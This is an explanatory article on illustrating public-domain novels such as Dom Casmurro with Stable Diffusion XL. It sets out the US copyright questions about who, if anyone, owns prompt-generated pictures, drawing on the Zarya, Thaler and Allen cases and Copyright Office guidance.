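# AI-generated illustrations of public-domain books: copyright in the pictures and the case for training only on public-domain works

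## How a public-domain novel becomes an AI illustration, and which copyright questions arise

Copyright lets an author control, for a limited time, who may copy, sell or adapt a work. When that time runs out, the work enters the public domain, and anyone may reprint, translate or illustrate it. Publishers have hired artists to illustrate such novels for more than a century. Since about 2022, people who cannot draw have been able to do something similar with an image generator, a program that makes a picture from a short written description called a prompt. It is usually easy to establish whether a novel is still under copyright, but the legal position of the picture is harder to settle because no person drew it and because developers generally train these programs on large numbers of pictures whose copyright other people still own.

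In *Illustrating Classic Brazilian Books using a Text-To-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), Mahlow, Zanella and colleagues, a group at three Brazilian universities, made pictures for five novels, a book of poems and an account of a war in the backlands, all from between 1875 and 1915. They used only public-domain texts to respect copyright. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion XL, which Stability AI released in July 2023 for anyone to download, and ran it on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. For each book they wrote five prompts and generated 300 images per prompt, for a total of 10,500 images across all the books, and then picked the best by hand.

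A year later, Mahlow, Zanella and colleagues explained more fully how they chose the pictures, in *Classic Brazilian Books Translated into Images with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They checked whether a picture matched the passage, whether its shapes, colours and textures were coherent, and whether it contained a stereotype. They also kept a set of failures to learn from. They report that pasting sentences from the book into the prompt often gave poor results, so somebody had to imagine the scene and describe it.

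They also scored the images automatically:

| Work | Author (year of death) | CLIP score | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Senhora* (1875) | José de Alencar (1877) | 20.28 | 3.86 |
| *O Cortiço* (1890) | Aluísio Azevedo (1913) | 20.11 | 3.76 |
| *A Viúva Simões* (1897) | Júlia Lopes de Almeida (1934) | 20.44 | 5.47 |
| *Dom Casmurro* (1899) | Machado de Assis (1908) | 17.96 | 5.91 |
| *Horto* (1900) | Auta de Souza (1901) | 21.05 | 6.35 |
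| *Os Sertões* (1902) | Euclides da Cunha (1909) | 18.71 | 6.20 |
| *Triste Fim de Policarpo Quaresma* (1915) | Lima Barreto (1922) | 18.94 | 7.87 |

The CLIP score, which has a maximum of 100, comes from a separate neural network that rates how well a picture fits a text. The Inception Score rises when an image classifier finds something clearly recognisable in each picture and different things across the set. Mahlow and colleagues conclude that *Horto* and *Policarpo Quaresma* did well on both measures. That is true of *Horto*, but *Policarpo Quaresma* has the third-lowest CLIP score of the seven books. The best and worst books are about 3 points apart, not much more than the standard deviation within a single book (1.3 to 2.4), so I would not put much weight on the ranking. CLIP also compares the picture with the prompt, not with the novel, which matters a good deal for *Dom Casmurro*.

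### From Machado's words to a picture

*Dom Casmurro* is the memoir of Bentinho, a lawyer who married the girl next door, Capitu, and came to believe that his friend Escobar had fathered her son. Readers still argue about whether she was unfaithful, and much of the argument goes through her eyes. In the Portuguese text on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, a dependant of Bentinho's family compares them to a gypsy's. Bentinho asks Capitu to let him look, and gropes for a comparison of his own until he settles on *olhos de ressaca*. The prompt draws on that scene and on an earlier description of her face:

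| Machado's Portuguese | Plain meaning | Wording of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| olhos de cigana obliqua e dissimulada | eyes of a sidelong, dissembling gypsy | "oblique and concealed eyes" |
| fluido mysterioso e energico | a mysterious and forceful fluid | "Mysterious and energetic fluid" |
| como a vaga que se retira da praia, nos dias de ressaca | as a wave pulls back off the sand when the surf is violent | "like the wave that retreats from the beach, on hangover days" |
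| Morena, olhos claros e grandes | dark, with big light-coloured eyes | "Brunette, clear and large eyes" |
| a bocca fina e o queixo largo | a fine mouth and a broad chin | "a thin mouth and wide chin" |

The prompt is close to a word-for-word translation, but it accidentally renders *ressaca* as a hangover. The word means the backwash of a rough sea and, in everyday Portuguese, also a hangover. Mahlow and colleagues plainly knew the right sense, since they gloss the phrase as "sea surge eyes" in their text. *Morena* can refer to dark hair or brown skin, while "brunette" normally refers to hair. The prompt also asks for "Just eyes" but then specifies a nose, a mouth and a chin.

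Stable Diffusion XL is a diffusion model, so what it does with these words depends on how its developer trained it. During training the developer takes a picture, compresses it into a small grid of numbers $z_0$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise go into the mix. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the picture's caption $c$, and has to guess the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$ small over a very large number of captioned pictures. A network that can tell noise from picture at every level can also run the process backwards, starting from pure noise. That is how it makes a new image:

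1. Two text encoders turn the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its words in context. "Hangover" goes in here, along with "wave" and "beach".
2. The program fills a grid with random noise. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels the grid is 128 by 128 with four numbers per cell, 48 times fewer numbers than the finished picture has.
3. The network guesses the noise in the grid once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$). The program then exaggerates the difference, using $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)]$ with a weight $w$ above 1, and this pulls the picture towards the prompt.
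4. The program removes a little of the estimated noise and repeats. Mahlow and colleagues used a schedule of 40 steps. The base model covered the first 80% of the denoising, and a second model, the refiner, took over the half-finished grid for the remaining 20% to sharpen the details.
5. A decoder expands the grid into pixels.

The 300 images of Capitu differ, although the prompt never changed, because each began from different noise. The 2025 article by Mahlow and colleagues describes the picture that the group selected, in which the face has a watery movement and there is a sea wave inside the iris. The marine metaphor came through despite the confusion with "hangover", presumably because "wave" and "beach" were enough. Nobody asked for a wave in the iris, but people did decide the colour of the eyes. Machado describes them only as *claros*, and Mahlow and colleagues settled on light brown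 and discarded most of the blue-eyed results.

Other prompts also gave only loose control over the pictures. One described the bedroom of Seixas, a character in *Senhora*, down to the umbrellas and walking sticks, and the pictures left out many of the objects. Mahlow and colleagues recommend shorter prompts. The omissions probably have a technical cause too. The text encoders in Stable Diffusion XL accept at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and standard software drops the rest, so the end of that prompt may never have reached the network. When the group asked for a man kneeling at a woman's feet, no image showed this, and in some the woman knelt instead. All 300 pictures of Aurélia, the heroine of *Senhora*, showed a white woman, although the prompt did not specify her skin colour. All 300 pictures of a man from the dry backlands of *Os Sertões* had dense vegetation in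 the background.

These results come from a 2024 study that used a 2023 model. Later generators follow long prompts and draw hands far better, so the failures are poor evidence of what a publisher would get today. The division of labour has changed less, since a person still describes and selects the images while the software determines most of what is on the page.

### Whether the book is free to use

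Mahlow and colleagues made sure they could use the stories by choosing old books. That choice does not affect whether anyone owns the picture of Capitu, whether Stability AI infringed anyone's rights in training the model, or whether the picture copies a protected work. People often confuse these questions, but a favourable answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether a book is in the public domain depends on how each country calculates the copyright term. In the United States, copyright in works published before 1978 lasts at most 95 years from publication, running to the end of the calendar year. In 2026, everything published before 1931 is in the public domain. Some works from 1931 to 1963 are too, because their owners failed to renew the copyright in its 28th year. For works by individual authors from 1978 on, the US term is the author's life plus 70 years. In 1988 Congress specified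 that the Copyright Act does not protect any work in the US public domain. The provision appears in the statutory notes on govinfo, the US government's publications site.

In Brazil, copyright lasts 70 years from 1 January after the author's death, and most of Europe has a similar rule. Júlia Lopes de Almeida was the last of the seven Brazilian authors to die, in 1934, so her work has been in the public domain in Brazil since the start of 2005. Copyright lasts longer in some countries. A licence note on UBC Wiki's *File:Alice par John Tenniel 03* lists 100 years after death for Mexico, 95 for Jamaica and 80 for Colombia.

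The same book can be in the public domain under one way of counting and still in copyright under the other. Graciliano Ramos published *Vidas Secas* in 1938 and died in 1953. Illustrators in Brazil have been able to use the novel freely since 2024, but its US copyright lasts until the end of 2033.

Each translation has its own copyright term. Machado de Assis's *Dom Casmurro* has been in the public domain for decades, but the first English translation dates from 1953. According to the website American Literature, that translation is still under copyright, so the site used Google Translate for its edition. Mahlow and colleagues avoided the problem by working from the Portuguese. Someone who pastes a passage of the 1953 translation into a prompt is copying from a protected book, though a sentence or two may well be too little to matter.

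### Whether anyone owns the picture

Copyright protects original expression but not ideas. A work is original if its author made it independently and with at least a little creativity. Giving Capitu the sea in her eyes is an idea, and it comes from Machado's novel, so any artist may draw her that way. One artist's particular drawing, with its own line, shading and arrangement, is expression, and others may not copy it without permission while its copyright lasts.

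An illustration of a novel is a derivative work, a new work based on an earlier one. While the novel is under copyright, only the copyright owner may make or authorise such works. Once the novel enters the public domain, anyone may make them, but illustrators get rights only in what they add. Under the US statute (text on govinfo), copyright in a derivative work "extends only to the material contributed by the author of such work". The same section denies protection to any part of a work that uses protected material unlawfully, so an illustrator who infringes may have no copyright in that part and may also owe damages.

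The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of an old book with a new introduction, where the notice might credit the text to John Doe in 1941 and the introduction to Mary Smith in 2008. The office explains in another guide that, even after a new version appears, other people may still base their own derivative works on the same public-domain work.

John Tenniel's drawings for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865) show how this works with a human illustrator. Lewis Carroll wrote the story and Tenniel drew its 42 pictures, so Tenniel was the author of the drawings and had no claim on the story. According to the web page *About John Tenniel's illustrations*, Carroll had Tenniel alter drawings even after the engravers had cut the blocks. But Tenniel generally chose the scenes himself, as Frankie Morris shows from his letters in *The Draftsman and the Don* (Lutterworth Press, 2023). Carroll's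 instructions did not make him the author of the drawings.

An illustrator does not always own the copyright in the pictures, and Tenniel apparently did not keep his. He charged £138 for the set, though his usual rates would have come to around £230. Morris thinks that even this low fee included an outright sale of the copyright. The evidence is indirect, since it consists of there being no sign that anyone asked Tenniel's permission before putting the drawings on biscuit tins, wallpaper and playing cards.

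Other artists could illustrate the story once its copyright ended. The Met's catalogue entry *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* dates the expiry to 1906 and reports that the publisher William Heinemann then commissioned new pictures from Arthur Rackham. The University of Maryland Libraries' *Alice Illustrated Around the World* gives 1907, which fits the British term of the time, 42 years from publication. Some critics thought Rackham's edition, published in 1907, close to sacrilege. Tenniel, the first illustrator, died in 1914, so his drawings have been in the public domain since 1985 in life-plus-70 countries. They are also in the public domain in the United States, however the term is calculated.

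New books have the same layers. Carambaia has published a Brazilian edition of Machado de Assis's *Dom Casmurro* with illustrations by Carlos Issa and an afterword by Hélio Guimarães. Anyone may reprint the novel, but copying Issa's pictures requires permission.

Mahlow and colleagues had roughly the same role as Carroll did with his illustrator, Tenniel. They supplied descriptions, looked at the resulting pictures, and accepted or refused them, but a neural network generated the pictures from random noise. An illustrator usually has rights in what they added, and it is unclear who, if anyone, added the wave in Capitu's iris. The US Copyright Office refuses to register pictures whose maker only wrote prompts, though some lawyers and some other countries take a different view.

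### Whether the training or the picture infringes

Infringement requires copying, so two artists who independently draw similar pictures of Capitu have not infringed each other's rights. In the United States, an owner has to prove that the other party copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Owners often lack direct proof of copying and rely instead on the other party's access to the work and the resemblance between the two. Good intentions are no defence, and a person can infringe without knowing that the source was under copyright.

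With an image generator, copying can happen at two points. The developer copies pictures to train the model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Then a user's picture may come out too close to a protected one, even if it illustrates a public-domain book. Carroll's Alice is in the public domain, but Disney's 1951 animated version is protected in the US through 2046. A prompt that asks only for Alice in Wonderland may well produce Disney's version, and the public-domain status of Carroll's book is no defense for a publisher who prints it.

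Mahlow and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train AI models on copyrighted images without the artists' explicit consent. They could not have checked how far this applied to their own pictures, because Stability AI described Stable Diffusion XL's training set only as an internal dataset and did not list its contents. Artists and developers disagree about whether training on copyrighted images without permission is unlawful.

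### Public domain, CC0 and open licences

A developer who wants to avoid that dispute needs pictures that are free to use, either because they are in the public domain or because they are openly licensed. A public-domain picture has no copyright because the term ended, the owner gave up the rights or protection never arose. Owners can give up their rights with CC0, a tool from the non-profit Creative Commons. If the owner of a new photograph uses it to waive all copyright, others may treat the photograph like a public-domain work, without even crediting the photographer. An openly licensed picture is still under copyright, but its owner lets everyone reuse it on stated conditions, and a person who breaks them may be infringing. The most common condition is credit, which is easy to give under a single reproduction and much harder to give when a model has learned from millions of pictures.

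Stability AI lets anyone download Stable Diffusion XL for free, but it could not waive the rights of the people whose pictures it used to train the model.

The 2025 article by Mahlow and colleagues carries a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms. Under that licence, a publisher could not copy the article's text into a book for sale. The generated pictures in it are a harder case, because a copyright licence can only restrict what copyright protects. If nobody is the author of the pictures of Capitu's eyes, the publisher may print them without meeting the licence's conditions.

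## The view that nobody owns a picture made by prompting

The U.S. Copyright Office holds that nobody owns the copyright in a picture if the person who made it only wrote prompts and picked a result.

The best argument for this view is about commissions, and it is much older than image generators. Its fullest version is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the artist Jason Allen's lawsuit over a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. US courts generally treat the person who turns an idea into fixed expression as the author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort the data. The court held that she was not an author because she only described what her employer wanted and did none of the coding. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*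 (1990), a builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author either.

*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) had the opposite result. A man collected several maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. The court held that he could be the author because the firm only transcribed what he gave it.

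The cases therefore depend on who makes the expressive decisions between the instructions and the finished work. A collector who describes a painting, rejects several attempts and accepts the next one has not made those decisions, so the painter is the author. If software replaces the painter, the collector has done the same things, and he does not gain a copyright merely because there is no longer a painter to hold it. Software cannot hold one either, so nobody does. Rebutting this argument requires showing that prompting is more like directing the printer than commissioning the painter.

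### *Zarya of the Dawn* and the 2023 guidance

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney. The Office registered the book before learning from the press how the pictures were made. According to *A New Dawn for Copyright*, an account of the case by the law firm Manatt, the Office told Kashtanova in October 2022 that it would cancel the registration unless they could show that the book was a product of human authorship. Kashtanova's lawyers replied that Midjourney was merely a tool and that, even if it was not, the book was a compilation, meaning a work made by selecting and arranging existing material.

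In a February 2023 letter, quoted in Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023), the Office recognized Kashtanova as author of the text and of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of the Work's written and visual elements", but refused to register the pictures. It then replaced the old registration with a narrower one. It also accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures could count as human authorship.

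Kashtanova had reported trial and error with hundreds or thousands of prompts. They meant this as evidence of creative work, but the Office took it as a sign that each prompt gave them little control. One prompt in the correspondence described a hologram of an elderly white woman named Raya, with curly hair, inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The resulting picture showed a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who was not elderly.

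Three weeks after the letter, the U.S. Copyright Office turned its reasoning into a general policy, the *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). The Office starts from a question its head had raised about computers in the 1960s, whether the computer merely assisted a human author or a machine conceived and executed the work. When a person supplies only a prompt, the Office puts the picture in the second group. It compares prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". Someone who asks a text generator for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect to get one, but the software determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office concedes in a note that asking for revisions gives her more influence, but says the software still determines how to carry them out.

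### What *Thaler v. Perlmutter* decided

The commission argument also assumes that software cannot be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged that assumption in 2019, when he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a system he had built called the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and told the Copyright Office that the machine had made the picture autonomously. The Office refused the application, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025.

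The US Copyright Act does not define "author", so the court looked at how the statute uses the word. The copyright term usually depends on when the author dies, an author's widow, widower or children inherit certain rights, transfers need a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no lifespans in this sense, and no heirs, signatures or intentions. Wherever the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

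The court did not make any one of these features a requirement for authorship. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century copyright protected books by married women even though the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The court reasoned that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human. It also inferred that Congress accepted this meaning when it passed the current Act in 1976, because the Copyright Office had written the human-author rule into its manual in 1973.

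Thaler objected that companies can be authors. The statute does allow an employer to be "considered the author" of what an employee makes, but the court read this as transferring authorship from a human creator to the employer, so the provision cannot apply to a work with no human creator.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal. The Court turns away most appeals, and a refusal sets no precedent, so Bomboy (2026) reads too much into this one in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* by describing it as the justices agreeing with the government and the appeals court. The government had told the justices that the case was narrow and raised no broader question about registering works that people make with AI.

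The ruling leaves open most of what an illustrator would want to know:

- whether the Constitution, as well as the statute, requires a human author
- whether Thaler could have claimed the picture as the person who built and used the machine, an argument he had given up by not making it to the Office
- how much AI a human author may use before losing the copyright

The court mentioned the refusal of the *Zarya* pictures as an example of disagreement over the last of these and said that such disputes were "neither here nor there". It wrote that the rule requires only a human author, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, infers that it will have little practical effect because users can name themselves as the author. That may prove right in court, but it is not enough at the Copyright Office,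 which refused to register the *Zarya* pictures even though Kashtanova was the named author. *Thaler* is therefore strong authority that software cannot be an author, but not for the claim that a person who writes prompts is not one.

### Why prompting and choosing are not enough

The main source for that claim is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), published two months before the appeals court ruled. The Office had received more than 10,000 public comments on AI, about half of them on whether copyright protects AI output. It concluded that existing law could settle the question and that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result.

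The Office tested its own prompt on Google's Gemini, asking for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt, which The Art Newspaper (2025) reprinted in full, also included stylistic terms such as "cinematic lighting" and "highly detailed wood". The picture showed the glasses and pipe but not the detailed wood, and much of what it did show was not in the prompt. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, by a group that represents copyright owners, lists these unspecified details as the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and an incongruous human hand.

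A cat in a robe with a newspaper is an idea that thousands of different pictures would fit, and so is a woman with a thin mouth, a wide chin and eyes like a retreating wave. Midjourney's documentation, which the U.S. Copyright Office cites in its 2026 filing, warns users that anything they leave out "will be randomized" and that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

The filing also cites twelve pictures in Midjourney's documentation, all made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve show green ceramic owls, but the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes vary. The Office argues that the pictures would not differ so much if the prompt had determined the expression. Mahlow and colleagues got 300 different pictures from each of their prompts, which amounts to a larger version of the same test, though they did not intend it as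 one.

Allen replied that luck has never ruled out copyright. The Office agrees, and uses the randomness only as evidence of how much of the picture came from the software. Another reply is that a user can fix the starting noise so that the same prompt always gives the same picture. But being able to repeat a picture isn't the same as controlling it, since the user still has to look at it to find out what is in it. Consistency between pictures doesn't prove control either. Aurélia came out white every time without anyone asking, so that consistency came from the model and its training data.

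Some commenters on the report defended "authorship by adoption", the idea that picking the output that best matches your vision is a creative act. Schwabe's *Copyright Office Releases Second AI Report*, a law firm's summary, sets out their case. The Office answers that revising and resubmitting a prompt amounts to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. Effort does not strengthen the user's claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that copyright rewards originality, not labour.

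Defenders of adoption have a precedent in *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The appeals court remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might make an accidental variation and then "adopt it as his and copyright it". The Office reads this as a statement about a person's own accidents. The startled engraver's hand still made the mark. The builder in *M.G.B. Homes* also adopted the drawings he approved, but this gave him no copyright in them.

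Jackson Pollock is a harder example, since he could not say exactly where the paint would land. The report, in a passage that Boucher, one of the commenters, quotes on his website, distinguishes Pollock's work because he not only had a vision of the painting but also chose the colours and layers and put the paint on the canvas himself. National Law Review still finds the Office's conclusion hard to accept, because many artists work by making small random acts and keeping the ones they like. The objection has some force, but those artists also perform the acts themselves.

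The position is weaker for newer models, because the Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025. In its 2026 filing, the Office notes that Allen's case does not concern models, released from early 2025, that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Somebody who tells such a model to turn Capitu's head to the left, lighten her eyes and keep everything else the same has far more control than a Midjourney user had in 2022, so the twelve owls are weak evidence about such edits. The commission argument still applies, because clients also send artists notes, and even a client who sends thirty usually does not become an author. But at some level of detail the instructions begin to resemble those in the map case, and the Office has not said where that level is.

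### What a person can still own

The Office registers works that contain AI-generated material, but the copyright covers only what a person contributed. It had registered hundreds of such works by January 2025 and, by its own account, thousands by a year later.

One way to contribute is to give the generator your own work. An illustrator may draw Capitu in pencil and have the software turn the drawing into an oil painting. If her lines are still visible in the result, she owns that part, much as the author of any derivative work owns only the new material. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a hand drawing of a face with flowers that a generator made realistic. The registration covers the drawn elements that a viewer can still make out. Likewise, a writer owns any of their own sentences that remain in text a chatbot has edited.

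Arranging generated material can also be enough for copyright, as it was in *Zarya*, and a larger human work keeps its copyright when it includes AI pieces. The report's example is a film with AI-generated special effects. The film as a whole is copyrighted, even if the effects on their own are not.

Finally, a person can change the picture after the software has made it. Ordinary retouching by hand counts if it is creative enough. It is less clear whether editing with AI tools counts, and the best-known test is *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the image-software company Invoke, made it to find out how little human work the Office would accept. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) describes the process. Keirsey ran a short prompt for fractured glass, faces in the facets and spaghetti for hair through a customised version of Stable Diffusion XL, the model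 that Mahlow and colleagues used. He chose one of the three resulting pictures and edited it more than 35 times in about ten minutes, adding a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

He made these edits by inpainting, which means regenerating one region of a picture and keeping the rest. The user marks a region and usually writes a new prompt for it. The program puts noise back into the grid and removes it again step by step, and in a common version of the method it combines two grids at each step:

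$$z_{t-1} = m \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + (1-m) \odot z_{t-1}^{\text{old}}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. $z^{\text{new}}$ is the version the network is generating, and $z^{\text{old}}$ is the existing picture with a matching amount of noise added. So Keirsey chose the position of the third eye, and the network determined its appearance.

That division explains what he claimed. According to Invoke (2025), he asked for rights in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the regenerated parts and disclaimed the parts themselves. The Office refused registration in August 2024, then registered the picture on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) connects this with *Zarya*, where the Office also protected an arrangement of pieces that nobody owned. The pieces here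 were regions inside one picture rather than whole pictures on a page, as in *Zarya*.

A compilation needs several elements to put together. Keirsey placed many elements in relation to one another, so 35 choices made in ten minutes qualified for copyright, while choosing one picture out of hundreds does not. Patry, whose treatise on copyright the appeals court cites in *Thaler*, still thinks the changes were slight. He believes the Office changed its mind because Invoke's software had logged each edit and the company could show the choices behind them. He also points out that few artists will have such tools and lawyers from the start. The registration is an agency's decision on one company's evidence, and no court has had to decide how far it reaches.

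### An AI-illustrated *Dom Casmurro*

Suppose a small American publisher brings out Machado's 1899 Portuguese text with twenty generated pictures. The editor prompted Stable Diffusion XL with passages from the novel, made 300 pictures per prompt as Mahlow and colleagues did, and kept one from each batch. She retouched a few of the twenty, decided where to place them all in the book, and wrote a new preface.

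The U.S. Copyright Office's 2026 filing uses an example close to that of a public-domain novel with AI-generated illustrations. Someone who registers a new edition of a public-domain novel with illustrations and introductory material has to disclaim the novel and, by the same logic, any AI-generated material.

She has no claim to the raw pictures either, and choosing one from each batch of 300 does not give her a claim to it. Noticing the wave inside the iris took judgement, but the wave was already in the picture. The other 299 pictures in each batch have no copyright, though she can stop competitors from copying them by keeping them private.

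#### Machado's words in the prompt

In a note to its 2023 guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that some prompts may be creative enough for copyright to protect them as writing. That protection does not extend to the picture, so the Office treats the picture the same way whether the editor copied her prompts from the novel or wrote them herself.

Who wrote the words of the prompt would matter if a court disagreed with the Office and held that a sufficiently detailed prompt makes its writer the author of the picture. An editor who had imagined the scene and described it herself, down to the lamp and the half-open door, could then point to expression of her own. If she had pasted in Machado's sentences instead, the best descriptive choices in the prompt, including the comparison with a wave, would be his, and her claim would fail for lack of originality even under the rule most favourable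 to her.

If she had translated Machado's phrases into English, as Mahlow and colleagues did, she might claim the separate copyright in a translation. But a literal translation of a few phrases adds very little, and if she used a translation program, no human translated them. The accidental "hangover" is arguably the most original thing in Mahlow and colleagues' prompt. *Bell* suggests that a person may adopt such a slip as her own, but US copyright does not protect single words or short phrases.

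#### Retouching, layout and preface

Removing a sixth finger or sharpening an eyelash probably adds too little for copyright to protect, but an editor can own something new that she paints by hand. In the novel, Capitu scratches her own name and Bentinho's on a garden wall, and the editor might paint that wall behind her, with its cracks and crooked letters. Although the idea comes from Machado, the editor would own the copyright in her painting of the wall, but not in the generated face in front of it. If she made the wall by inpainting, she would, like Keirsey, have a possible claim to the arrangement of the parts but none to the letters themselves, and she would have made far fewer edits than his 35.

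The layout gives the editor a weaker claim than it gave Kashtanova. A comic artist arranges several panels on every page and fits words to each, while an editor who places twenty full-page pictures in a novel makes fewer decisions. If she put each picture next to the passage it depicts, a court might find the arrangement too obvious to protect. Her claim would be stronger if she had made choices such as which of the 148 short chapters get a picture, or whether to repeat Capitu's portrait late in the book, when Bentinho has stopped trusting her. Copyright covers the preface if she wrote it.

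| Part of the edition | What a competitor may take | What the publisher does on the application |
|---|---|---|
| Machado's text | All of it | Excludes it |
| Generated pictures, including the chosen ones | All of them, unless one reproduces somebody else's protected work | Excludes them as AI-generated artwork |
| Wall painted by hand | The idea and the picture underneath, without the painted wall | Claims it as the editor's artwork |
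| Any drawing of the editor's still visible in a picture | The subject, but not the way she drew it | Claims it as the editor's artwork |
| Choice and placement of the pictures | Any of the pictures, in a different arrangement | Claims the selection, coordination and arrangement, if creative enough |
| Preface | Its facts and ideas | Claims it as text |

A competitor could therefore take the unretouched pictures from the e-book and sell its own *Dom Casmurro* with the same Capitu on the cover. It would risk infringement only if it reproduced the whole sequence as the editor had arranged it. The retouched pictures are riskier to copy, because a competitor with only the finished version may be unable to tell which parts a person painted. Partly for this reason, the disclaimers put on public record which parts of the book the applicant does not claim.

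The publisher has to use the Standard Application, since the Office's simpler forms have no space for excluding material. A brief description of this material is enough, and the publisher doesn't have to list every tool or calculate what share of the book is AI-generated. The application should not name the AI or the company behind it as a co-author. Very small amounts of generated material need no disclaimer.

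US copyright exists when someone creates a work, with or without registration, but an American publisher generally has to register before it can sue, so a careless application can make it lose the lawsuit. If the Copyright Office learns later that a book contains undisclosed AI pictures, it may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard the registration if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused the claim had it known the truth. A publisher that registered earlier without mentioning the pictures can correct this with a supplementary registration. A publisher unsure what to write may state that the book contains AI-generated material, and the Office will then contact it to sort out the claim.

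## The view that the person who directs the model can be the author

Two artists have sued the U.S. Copyright Office for refusing to register their pictures. Each claims to have directed the software closely enough to be the author, much as a photographer is the author of what a camera records. Unlike Thaler, neither argues in court that a machine can be an author.

### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen made the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in 2022, and it won the fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair. He applied to register its copyright that September without mentioning that he had used AI. The Copyright Office knew about the prize from press coverage and asked him how he had made the picture.

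The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023) includes Jason Allen's account of how he made the picture with Midjourney. He began his prompt with a description of the subject and a second description for Midjourney to blend with it. Then he added terms for genre, tone, realism, colour, composition and period, and phrasing that he says makes a picture "pop". He revised and entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four pictures. He chose one, had Midjourney make four variations on it, and kept his favourite.

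He did the rest of the work outside the generator. In Photoshop he erased a crack in the floor near the main figures' feet, a misshapen tower and a blemish in the sky. He filled the gaps with a tool that generates or copies the missing patch, then used brushes, blurring and sharpening. Finally, he enlarged the picture with the program Gigapixel AI, which he conceded adds nothing original.

The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering the picture if Allen excluded what Midjourney had made. He declined, and the Office refused registration three times between December 2022 and September 2023, on the formal ground that he claimed the whole picture, including parts he had not authored. In June 2023 it accepted that his Photoshop edits were original enough to register, but three months later its Review Board said it lacked the information to decide. In its 2026 court filing, the Office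 says he "likely could have" registered the picture with a disclaimer.

Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024, and in August 2025 he asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) sets out his main arguments. He points out that under *Feist* the level of creativity that copyright requires is "extremely low", and that his picture won a state art competition. He also says that the Copyright Act does not restrict an artist's tools, so the Office should not try to "police a creator's methods". Finally, he relies on photography, where courts have long accepted the use of machines and the role of luck.

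The argument from *Feist* is the weakest of these. The Office never said that the picture lacked creativity. *Feist* also requires that the work originate with the person who claims it, and a prize is no evidence of that, since a client who commissions a prize-winning painting is still not its author.

Allen's stronger argument is that the Copyright Office is inconsistent about whether process matters. The Office cites *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a decision by the appeals court above the Colorado court and so binding on it, to argue that his 624 rounds of prompting don't entitle him to copyright. A company had spent long hours building digital models of Toyota's cars, and the court held that only the final product counts, however much skill went into it. But the Office examines the process when it asks applicants for their prompts. If only the product mattered, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*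 would easily pass the test for creativity. The Office's best answer is that a finished picture can show whether it is creative, but not who supplied the creativity.

The evidence for Allen's claim to detailed control is thin because he would not disclose his prompts. He said that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick. Neither the Copyright Office nor the court has seen the prompts, so the judge can't compare what Allen asked for with what he got.

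The Office adds that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. It says that at each stage he could only accept or reject the whole picture. This is slightly overstated, since the variations feature carried the style and composition of a chosen picture into the next four pictures, but Allen could not specify which features to keep and which to change.

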